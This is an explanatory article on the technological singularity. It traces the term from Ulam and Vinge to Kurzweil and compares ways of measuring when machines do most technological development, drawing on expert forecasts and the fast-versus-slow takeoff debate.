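# The technological singularity as the point where computers take over most technological development, and how it differs from gradual automation

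## What people have meant by "technological singularity"

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future break in the course of technological progress, which most writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring about. Some use the term to mean a steep rise in the pace of change, others the arrival of machines more intelligent than any person, and many mean both. It can also refer to the point at which computers, rather than people, do most of the work of developing new technology. The alternative is gradual automation, in which machines take over research tasks one after another and the pace of progress never changes abruptly.

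Research and development (R&D) is the work of finding new knowledge and turning it into working technology. Testing two hundred salts for a better battery is research, and turning the best salt into a cell that a factory can make by the million is development. Compute is the computing hardware and processing time available for training, testing and running AI systems. A laboratory with 1,000 chips and thirty days has 30,000 chip-days of compute, which it can use for one large training run or for thirty experiments of 1,000 chip-days each.

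A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount every year, and exponentially if it gains the same percentage every year. Savings of $1,000 at 7 per cent interest earn $70 in the first year and about $138 in the eleventh, because the interest earns interest. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double, which here is a little over ten years. Under exponential growth it stays the same however large the quantity becomes, so an account of $1 million at 7 per cent also doubles in a little over ten years.

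### From an obituary to a date

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word "singularity" in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), a memorial of his friend, who was a founder of modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. His account of the conversation is a single sentence and does not mention intelligent machines. Ulam did not say which of them chose the word, though later writers usually credit von Neumann.

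Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the term to machine intelligence. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* reproduces a 2001 interview in which he dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a scientific panel in 1982. It also excerpts a short piece he published in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, in which he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He compared the result to the centre of a black hole, which no outside observer can see into. He thought novelists already felt the effect, because a writer who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep its world intelligible. In the interview he said the future would be opaque because, after such a transition, "the creative impetus would not be from us".

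Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He named four routes to it: computers, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware, and he was confident largely because hardware had improved steadily over the preceding decades. He argued that progress driven by such an intelligence would be much faster and would include the creation of still more intelligent successors, as the statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965. Vinge thought that von Neumann, by contrast, had been thinking of ordinary progress. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge wrote, there would only be a glut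 of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

Vinge expected that one sign of the approaching singularity would be automation replacing higher and higher levels of work, until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work. He also described how the singularity might fail to arrive if hardware stopped improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The world would then have very powerful computers but no runaway, which he called both a golden age and an end of progress. Automated design is therefore both a precondition and a consequence of the singularity in Vinge's account, since machines have to take over a good deal of engineering before any of them is superhuman.

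The word's meaning soon shifted. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes lines from a 1989 story in the magazine *Analog* that mention only the speed of change. In them, a character credits Vinge with foreseeing a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms everyone.

Speed is also central for Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the term to a wide public. He defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is "so rapid, its impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed". He held that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the whole twentieth century achieved only about as much as twenty years would at the pace of 2000. People miss this, he argued, because exponential growth is deceptive at first. In his example, a lake's owner goes on holiday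 when lily pads cover less than 1 per cent of the water. The pads double every few days, and seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, are enough to cover the whole lake before he returns. Kurzweil wrote that the growth rates stay finite but look vertical to an unenhanced human being.

The date he chose was 2045, as the Los Angeles Times' review *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045* reported. The research group AI Impacts has reconstructed his reasoning, which runs mostly on hardware:

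1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
2. The world by then spends about $10¹² a year on computing, which is 10⁹ purchases of $1,000 each. A year's production therefore comes to at least 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations per second, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ computations per second. At the same spending a year's production is 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of those brains.

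Kurzweil placed the singularity at the third step and denied that the second was enough. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) objects that his argument gives no reason to choose a factor of a billion, and that machines equal to all human brains might well transform the world in the early 2030s. It adds that Kurzweil agreed rapid progress in software was necessary but gave no timetable tying it to progress in hardware. The first objection is hard to answer, because an exponential curve has no special point. Kurzweil wrote of a "knee" where the curve turns upward, but the knee's position depends on the scale of the graph. Any date read off such a curve therefore depends on a decision about how much is enough. The publisher's summary of Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), still gives 2045, but now as the date by which people will be able to connect their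 brains directly to AI.

### Nine meanings and three schools

By the late 2000s the term had so many uses that Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew up a taxonomy of nine meanings from the literature in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009).

- Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
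- Self-improving technology: better tools make it quicker to develop the next tools, whether or not any of them is intelligent.
- Intelligence explosion: intelligent systems improve themselves, and each gain in intelligence helps to produce the next.
- Superintelligence: someone creates an intelligence greater than the human kind.
- Prediction horizon: rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to forecast from present knowledge.
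- Phase transition: a new form of organisation replaces the old one, as when machines succeed humanity or individuals merge into a larger whole.
- Complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings rising rewards and rising instability, until a crisis forces the system to work differently.
- Inflexion point: progress follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment in the middle when acceleration gives way to slowing.
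- Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity at a finite date, which few people, if any, think plausible.

In the inflexion-point sense, the singularity is the start of a slowdown, which is nearly the opposite of what Kurzweil meant. Sandberg noted other ambiguities across the meanings. A singularity might happen to one small group or to the whole economy, and on any timescale from computer time to historical time. He found that writers, including Vinge, often combine several meanings, and that some critics wanted to abandon the term. Others dismissed the whole subject because they took "singularity" in its mathematical sense, as a point where a quantity becomes infinite, and infinite progress is physically absurd. This objection rules out only the ninth of the nine meanings. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, the word is now seldom used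 by researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

A shorter and better-known classification comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he described three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim. The core claim of the accelerating-change school, Kurzweil's, is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the amount of change ahead. Its strong claim is that this change follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions. The core claim of the event-horizon school, Vinge's, is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. The intelligence-explosion school follows Good in arguing that, because intelligence produces technology,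 technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict, as Yudkowsky pointed out using Moore's law, the long-standing trend of the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. Extending that trend past the first smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099 contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the intelligence-explosion claim, under which progress would outpace the old trend once faster minds were working on it.

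### How the meanings come apart

Progress can accelerate without superintelligence. If Kurzweil's account of the twentieth century is even roughly right, progress accelerated for a hundred years while people did nearly all the inventing. Accelerating progress can also be predictable, because a quantity that reliably doubles every two years is easy to forecast.

Machines can also overtake people without any acceleration, which Sandberg calls a linear takeover. Human ability stays constant at X, while machine ability grows linearly as Y(t) = a + bt. Suppose people score 100 on some scale, and machines start at 10 and gain 5 points a year. The machines draw level after eighteen years and lead from then on. This may still come as a surprise, because people are less sensitive to differences far below the human level than to differences near it, so steady improvement can look like long stagnation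 followed by a leap.

The future can become unpredictable without acceleration or superhuman minds. Sandberg illustrates this with a model from Hamacher, a critic of Kurzweil and Vinge, in which producers decide how much to make based on the last price, and that amount sets the next price. Depending on the shapes of the supply and demand curves, prices may settle down, repeat in a cycle or become chaotic. In the chaotic case, a small error in measuring today's market grows exponentially, even if the economy isn't growing. If the error doubles each year, an uncertainty of 1 per cent exceeds 100 per cent after seven years, and the market can't be forecast beyond that point.

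Superintelligence need not make the future completely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrated the strong event-horizon claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A person would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move. But a spectator who cannot guess its next move can still predict with some confidence that it will beat an amateur.

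Sandberg thought it likely that several of the changes would occur together, though they don't have to. Distinguishing the meanings matters most when assessing evidence. A graph of falling chip prices, for example, is relevant to accelerating change but provides little evidence about whether an AI system could redesign itself. Sandberg judged that historical growth data can probably neither support nor refute the intelligence-explosion and prediction-horizon models.

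### Who does the work

None of the nine meanings specifies how much of the work machines do, though several presuppose that they do a great deal. The singularity can also be defined by that share alone, as the date at which machines do more than half of technological development by some stated measure. This date is the takeover threshold, where "takeover" refers to work, not to a seizure of power. The closest meaning in Sandberg's survey is the linear takeover, and Vinge's remark about the creative impetus suggests a similar idea, but the threshold is a weaker condition than either, since machines could do most of the work while the best human researchers remained better at the hardest parts.

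Defining the singularity as the point where machines do most technological development also leaves open how fast progress will be. If machines did 49 per cent of the work last year and do 51 per cent this year, they have passed the threshold, but engineers may notice no change. Gradual automation is the view that the transition goes roughly like this. Machines keep taking over tasks and their share may well pass one half, but the year when that happens is much like the years before and after it. Vinge already saw the early stages in 1993, in programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design that freed people from low-level drudgery. Those who expect a sharp break hold that automation changes the pace of progress, because the machines that do the research are also improved by it.

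## The point at which computers do most technological development

By some measures, computers have done most technological development for decades, and by others they have barely started. The measures differ because "most", "do" and "technological development" can each mean several things.

### What counts as doing the work

A machine can assist with a task, carry it out under supervision, or direct it. In the search for a better battery salt, an AI system assists a chemist if it suggests papers for her to read. It carries out the work if it tests two hundred salts and gives her the results to check. It directs the work if it decides to look for a new salt, and later decides to give up on salts and pursue a different kind of battery.

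Some published figures measure only AI assistance. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports an expert panel's forecast that generative AI could assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030. A person may still do nearly all the work in those hours.

Time savings are harder to classify as replacement or help. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. Among adults who use AI at work, 26 per cent said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, and 59 per cent of Anthropic's staff said the same. If a task that took four hours now takes one, AI has replaced three-quarters of the labour, but the person who spent that hour giving instructions and correcting mistakes could fairly describe the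 AI's work as help.

Some writers mean that computers would direct the development. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, links the singularity to AI that autonomously drives scientific discovery and technological development. He says this could happen without human oversight, under close human guidance or somewhere in between, and that the outcome is more a choice than an inevitability. His optimism depends on future AI systems having a modular structure that people can inspect and modify, which he thinks today's neural networks lack. If he is right that people have a choice, machines might become able to direct research but never do so, because people preferred to keep that role.

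The most practical definition includes supervised work. A machine does a task if it turns an instruction into a usable result, even if people set the goal and check the outcome. Directing development is a separate, stricter threshold, which machines cross when they make most of the important decisions about what to develop.

### Compilers, chip design and the base year

A compiler is a program that translates the code a programmer writes into instructions that a processor can carry out. In the early years of computing, people did this by hand. If a programmer writes 1,000 lines and the compiler turns them into 10,000 instructions, the compiler has done the whole translation, which would have taken a person longer than writing the original lines. If work is measured by the time it would take a person, compilers have done most programming for decades, yet hardly anyone would say that computers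 took over software development when compilers arrived.

The problem is the list of tasks. On a list of what programmers did in 1950, translation takes up many hours, and machines have since taken over nearly all of it. On a list for 2020 it takes up almost none, because almost nobody still did it by hand, and the compiler counts as an ordinary tool. A measure of the machines' share therefore needs a base year, preferably one just before the systems in question came into use. The share can then be written as

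M = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where wᵢ is the fraction of working hours that people spent on task i in the base year, and sᵢ is the fraction of that task that machines now do. The takeover threshold is the date when M passes one half.

Chip-design software is a harder case than the compiler because it makes choices. A modern processor has billions of transistors, too many for engineers to place one at a time. Engineers use a specialised language to describe what a circuit should do, and software selects the components, positions them and routes the wires between them. It searches through arrangements that no engineer will ever see, and its choices affect the chip's speed and power use. If every choice counts equally, software has made most chip-design decisions for many years. But engineers decide what the chip is for, how much power it may draw and which layouts to reject. A count of decisions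 therefore needs weights, as a count of hours does, and there is no obvious unit for the importance of a decision.

Fixing the base year also has a drawback. Cheap automated labour lets researchers do work they would never have attempted by hand, such as running 10,000 variants of an experiment instead of ten. None of this additional work appears on the base-year list. If it were added and counted by the hours people would have needed to do it, machines would seem to do almost everything, even if most of the extra variants were worthless. Since the fixed list understates the contribution of machines and an open-ended list overstates it, a careful claim about the threshold would give both figures.

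### One laboratory, several answers

Suppose that researchers at an AI laboratory spend 30 per cent of their time writing code, 40 per cent on experiments and analysis, and 30 per cent on choosing what to do. They then bring in an AI system that does 80 per cent of the coding, 20 per cent of the experiments and analysis, and none of the choosing. Its share of the work is

M = (0.30 × 0.80) + (0.40 × 0.20) + (0.30 × 0) = 0.24 + 0.08 + 0 = 0.32

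On the same day in the same laboratory, the AI system writes 80 per cent of the code, does 32 per cent of the hours of work and makes none of the decisions. When AI companies announce how much of their code AI writes, they are reporting the first of these measures.

When tasks are counted instead of hours, AI's share of the work depends on how the work is divided. If the laboratory's managers list ten coding tasks, four experimental tasks and one decision-making task, AI does most of the work on ten of the fifteen tasks, but only on one of six if they treat coding as a single task.

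Money is a poor measure for a different reason. As an AI system gets cheaper, its share of spending shrinks, even if it does the same work. Suppose a researcher costs $100 an hour, and the AI system costs $1 for each hour of human labour it replaces. If it replaces 32 of every 100 hours, the laboratory pays $6,800 to people and $32 for AI, which is less than half a per cent of the bill. Measuring value by results is also hard, because one well-chosen question can be worth more than a thousand well-run experiments on a bad one.

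The choice of base year changes the AI system's measured share of the work. Of every 100 hours of work, people now do 68: 6 on coding, 32 on experiments and analysis, and 30 on choosing. A new survey of their time would put coding at only 9 per cent. With weights from that survey, the AI system's share is about 16 per cent, half the earlier figure. A laboratory that updated its weights every year could automate task after task without the machines' measured share rising much, because each task would drop out of the count as people stopped doing it.

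If AI did all of this laboratory's coding, M would rise only to 0.38, which is below the threshold of 0.50. To pass the threshold, AI would also have to do more than half of the experiments and analysis. If it ran and analysed every experiment while its share of the coding stayed at 80 per cent, M would be 0.64, although people would still choose every question.

Whether machines do most of the development in that last case is debatable. They do most of the labour, and the laboratory's output depends heavily on how many copies of the system it can run. But scientists routinely credit a discovery to the head of a laboratory who chose the question and never touched the equipment. People also still supply all of the creative impetus in this laboratory, which does not fit Vinge's remark that it would no longer come from them. The share of hours is the better measure for estimating how many researchers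 a project needs, while the share of decisions matters more to someone worried about who controls the direction of technology.

### Removing one side

Another approach is to compare how much output would fall without the AI system and without the people. If the laboratory needs coding, experiments and choices in fixed proportions, losing the AI system would reduce output by 32 per cent, because people who had been doing 68 of every 100 hours of work would have to do all of it in the same 68 hours. Without the people, nobody would choose what to do, and output would fall to zero once the AI system had finished the work already assigned to it.

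These losses add up to 132 per cent, so they cannot be shares of a whole. This happens whenever two parties need each other. Game theorists then divide the credit with the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which they could join. If people start alone, they produce 68 per cent of the total, and AI then adds 32. If AI starts alone, it produces nothing, and people then add 100. On average, AI adds 16 per cent and people add 84. AI gets half the credit it would get from a count of hours, because it can do nothing useful alone.

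The result of the removal test also depends on how long people are absent. If they left for an afternoon, the AI system could work through experiments they had already chosen, and the loss would be slight. After a year, the laboratory would have nothing left to do. The test also overstates the contribution of old tools. Software companies would nearly stop working without compilers, but that shows very little about who develops the software. Removal is a good test of dependence, but a laboratory can depend completely on machines that do a small part of its research.

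### One field or all of them

The laboratory in the example does AI R&D, the part of R&D that produces better AI systems. Most technological development is other work, such as drug trials, crop breeding, engine tests and new manufacturing processes. If AI R&D makes up 5 per cent of all R&D hours, machines could do all of it and still do only 5 per cent of technological development. There are therefore at least two takeover thresholds, one for AI R&D and one for all R&D, and many years could separate them.

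Sacher and Cotter's survey found that over half of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of US workers in general. If the staff are right, AI could be capable of most of the work at one leading AI company by then. They know the newest systems well, but their employer's success depends on such progress, and much of their work is of a kind AI already handles well.

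In the same study, 39 per cent of US adults and 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel Prize-level discovery by 2030. Such a discovery would not show what share of research machines do. An AI system could make one while machines still did a small fraction of all research, and machines could do most of the routine work in every field without making a famous discovery.

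### Crossing the threshold without an explosion

None of these definitions specifies how fast technology improves. In Sandberg's linear takeover, machine ability climbs steadily past a fixed human level, and nothing accelerates. Machines' share of the work can also grow without any acceleration. Suppose a field does 100 units of research a year, and machines do 10 of them. Each year machines take over 5 more units from people, who move to other jobs. After eight years machines do half the research, and after nine they do more than half. The field still does 100 units a year, so its pace has not changed.

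If people keep working and machines add to their output, the total grows. Suppose people contribute a constant 100 units a year, while the machines' contribution starts at 10 units and rises by 5 each year. The total rises from 110 to 200 by the eighteenth year, when machines contribute as much as people. But it rises by the same 5 units every year, so the percentage gain falls from 4.5 per cent at the start to 2.5 per cent when the two contributions are equal.

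Sandberg describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson as essentially an economic version of the linear takeover. In Hanson's model, machines that can replace skilled workers are at first too expensive, so firms buy only ordinary computers, which tend to raise demand for skilled workers. As the machines get cheaper, firms begin to replace workers with them, and wages fall along with the price of computers. The shift from a mostly human to a mostly machine workforce could take only a few years.

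Hanson's economy then grows at least ten times as fast as today's, with output doubling in months. It grows this fast partly because factories can build more machine workers to meet demand, whereas people have to grow up first, and partly because Hanson assumed that computers improve faster than other technology. He did not assume that faster economic growth speeds up technological progress. Sandberg notes that this effect would make the transition even quicker. Machines could therefore take over work rapidly, even with an economic boom, without the feedback that an intelligence explosion requires, in which better machines speed up research.

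### How published milestones compare

Forecasters rarely use the takeover threshold. They prefer milestones defined by what AI can do, usually all of some kind of work, because this avoids the problem of how to weight different tasks. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses the "automated coder", an AI system that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company by doing all of its coding. In the example laboratory, such a system would do 38 per cent of the hours of work, if nothing else changed.

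*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes a much stronger milestone, AI Systems for AI R&D Automation (ASARA). These systems could handle the entire cycle of AI development without people, from formulating research questions and designing experiments to implementing, testing and refining new AI systems. They would also make the choices that people kept in the example. Eth and Davidson expect that, soon after the first such system, its developers could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today. Machines would then make up nearly all AI researchers by headcount, rather than a bare majority.

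A series of surveys by AI Impacts uses two milestones that go beyond research. In the third, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that they can do the same for every occupation.

| Milestone | Field | Condition | Hours AI would do in the example laboratory |
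|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Coding at an AI company | AI can do all of it | 38% |
| Takeover threshold for AI R&D | AI R&D | Machines do more than half of the work | Just over 50% |
| ASARA | AI R&D | AI can do all of it, including the choice of questions | 100% |
| HLMI | Every task | Machines can do each one better and more cheaply than people | 100% |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Machines can do each one better and more cheaply than people | 100% |

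The percentages assume that the laboratory uses AI for everything it can do. The milestones in the table don't guarantee this, because all of them except the takeover threshold concern what machines can do, whether or not people let them do it. Even specialists confuse capability with use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption.

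Machines could take over most work long before they take over all of it. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of the tasks people do for pay AI could feasibly automate. The median answer was 21.5 per cent at the time, 40 per cent in five years and 60 per cent in ten. The median respondent also gave AI an even chance of being able to do 90 per cent of tasks within 25 years and 99 per cent within 50. On these forecasts, AI becomes able to do half of all tasks between 2023 and 2028, but has only an even chance of reaching 99 per cent by 2068. Someone who reads a forecast of full automation as the date when machines take over most work could therefore be wrong by forty years. The figures are guesses, and they differed significantly from one conference to another.

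### What AI researchers expect

The AI Impacts surveys are the longest-running record of what AI researchers expect on these questions. Katja Grace has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15 per cent) took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote, the team tried to avoid hearing mainly from people with strong views by describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress and by paying respondents. The team assigned many questions at random, so 1,714 people answered the one about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Earlier rounds had shown that wording affects the answers, so the team asked some respondents for the year by which an event would reach a certain probability, and others for the probability that it would happen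 within a certain number of years.

In 2023 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. For full automation of labour, the corresponding years were 2037 and 2116.

The latest results come from the survey the team ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio reports a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so the expected wait has shrunk from 45 years to 18. The 50 per cent date for the automation of all occupations is 2098.

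The newer sample is weaker in some respects. The team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues used to build the invitation list. The answers were more than eighteen months old when the results appeared, so respondents had not seen any of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Both problems probably make the dates too late, if people at the leading companies expect faster progress than academics do and recent systems have led others to forecast earlier dates.

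Grace says low response rates are normal for a survey of this size, citing an analysis in which the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10 per cent. In 2023 her team compared some respondents with non-respondents. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84 per cent as likely as average to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Grace regards the forecasts as rough estimates.

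A bigger problem is the 56 years between the two milestones. Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, and full automation should become feasible no later than HLMI. The organisers say that the reason for the gap is unclear, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. The blogger thezvi suggested in *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 round, that respondents may have expected people to bar machines from at least one job somewhere, which would mean that they ignored the instruction to disregard adoption. Whatever the reason, researchers who think about tasks give a much earlier date than those who think about jobs, which is a good reason not to rely on any single year.

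AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range of dates. Its reanalysis combines the 2023 survey answers about tasks and occupations, and gives a 20 per cent chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave an 80 per cent chance that machine intelligence would dramatically raise the rate of global technological improvement (for example, tenfold) within thirty years of machines being able to do every task better than people (HLMI). The median chance that machines would by then be vastly better than people at all professions was 60 per cent. Respondents also assessed the argument that if AI systems do nearly all R&D, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median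 respondent gave this argument "about even" odds of being broadly correct, and 54 per cent rated it about even or better, compared with 51 per cent in 2016. Most respondents therefore expected a large acceleration eventually but were unsure whether it would be quick.

Field, Douglas and Krueger found a similar division more recently when they interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The researchers agreed that AI systems could come to improve themselves recursively but disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. Such a small sample is better evidence of the kinds of disagreement than of how common each view is.

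The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20 per cent, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave it 8 per cent. In scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18 per cent, apparently among the superforecasters, which is more than double their original figure but still means they thought it unlikely.

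## What makes a transition sharp or gradual

A transition can be sharp in at least four senses, and it may be sharp in one but gradual in another. Progress may jump above its earlier trend, the transition may take little calendar time, the growth rate may rise and stay high, or one project may pull far ahead of everyone else while the wider economy carries on as before. Six years of AI progress in two years would seem sharp to most people, though forecasters in the pilot study thought this scenario unlikely.

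### Sharp by one measure, gradual by another

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If a record normally rises by 2 points a year and one invention adds 30, the jump equals fifteen years of progress. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reported that her team searched 37 technological trends for such jumps and found ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress, and five that added between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events beat the expected trend by at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too unclear for the team to conclude much from them.

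Progress can jump on one measure but not on another. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful by weight. But they were so expensive that their explosive power per dollar was comparable to that of conventional bombs.

Whether a transition looks sharp can also depend on which curve is fitted to past growth. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace calculates that it came around 400 years early if the earlier growth in ship size is treated as linear or exponential. But British warships had been growing along a steeper curve, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Shipbuilders then took about forty years to produce a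 larger ship.

Gradual progress can cause a jump in performance when a technology must pass a threshold before it can do a task at all. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record-holding passenger ship. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could already reach 30 miles per hour, about the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909, but early planes flew only hundreds of feet. Aircraft gained speed and range gradually, but the extra speed did not affect the Atlantic record until a plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across.

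A jump need not lead to faster progress afterwards. Builders took seven thousand years to raise the record height for a structure from 5 metres to 13. Then the Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, the last of them 146.5 metres high, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, kept improving after a breakthrough. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected kind that worked at around 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). The following year they found a related material that worked above 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was around 125. Grace thinks the new materials brought a new rate of progress more than a single jump.

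Whether one project gets far ahead of the others is a separate question from how fast the technology improves. If a thousand companies together doubled world output in a year, growth would be extremely sharp even though no single company had gotten far ahead. A single laboratory could also secretly have a system years ahead of its rivals' systems while the economy grew at its usual pace.

### How fast is a fast takeoff?

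Takeoff is the transition from AI having a small influence on the world to AI having an overwhelming one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they take. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, explains that he measures this time from when machines reach human-level intelligence to when one becomes radically superintelligent.

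Cotton-Barratt and Ord draw the boundaries differently from Bostrom. They call a takeoff fast if it lasts months, weeks or days, and slow if it lasts years or decades. A six-month takeoff would be moderate by his definition and fast by theirs.

How sharp the transition looks also depends on where the measurement starts. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures the time from when AI can do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it can do all of them. Its forecast, which assumes that AGI arrives by 2100, gives about a 50 per cent chance that this takes less than three years. The chance falls to about 30 per cent if the measurement runs from 20 to 100 per cent of AI R&D instead. The author expects AI to automate its own research earlier than the rest of the economy, so by the time AI can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks, AI R&D would already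 be well over a fifth automated and advancing quickly.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins. If output doubles in T years, its annual growth rate is

g = 2^(1/T) − 1

which gives about 19 per cent for a four-year doubling and 100 per cent for a one-year doubling. At 3 per cent a year, roughly the recent pace, output takes about 23 years to double.

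Suppose world output is 100. In a slow takeoff, it might rise to 119, 141, 168 and 200 over four years, then double to 400 in the fifth. In a fast takeoff, it might rise to only 113 over the same four years, then double to 226 in the fifth. Christiano's slow takeoff is still extremely fast by ordinary standards, with growth about six times the recent rate even before the one-year doubling. Bostrom might well have called it a moderate takeoff. Christiano expected a gap of years, not decades, between AI that brings growth of 50 per cent a year and AI that brings 100 per cent.

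Christiano meant the comparison to apply at other speeds too, so that in a gradual takeoff an eight-year doubling would also come before a two-year one. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied this general form to estimates of past world output and found only two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years, though the records are sparse. That second period includes the beginnings of agriculture, so the spread of farming would count as a fast takeoff under the general test, even though it took six thousand years.

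Steady percentage growth in AI output can also fail the test. The discussion under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year, the total rises from 101 to 200 in the four years AI output takes to climb from about 1 to 100, then reaches 400 the next year. This is almost exactly on the boundary, and slight growth in human output would make the takeoff slow. If AI output multiplies by five each year instead, the total is only 133 when the first one-year doubling begins, up from 100 four years earlier, so the takeoff is fast.

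In that discussion, a commenter who was evidently Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff by this test from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50. He put nearly all of it on outcomes close to the boundary, and less than 10 per cent on much more abrupt ones. He also thought the simple model exaggerates the speed, because people and AI working together produce more than the sum of what each produces alone. Another commenter thought this effect was small enough to ignore.

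### Whether weaker versions come first

Christiano's case for a slow takeoff begins with the fact that a worse version of something is easier to build, so someone will make a slightly less capable AI system before anyone makes an extremely capable one. Yudkowsky, who debated him in 2021, accepts this but thinks it proves little, because the interval between the two may be tiny. For example, an hour before the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, the pile of uranium and graphite was almost critical but still useless as a source of power.

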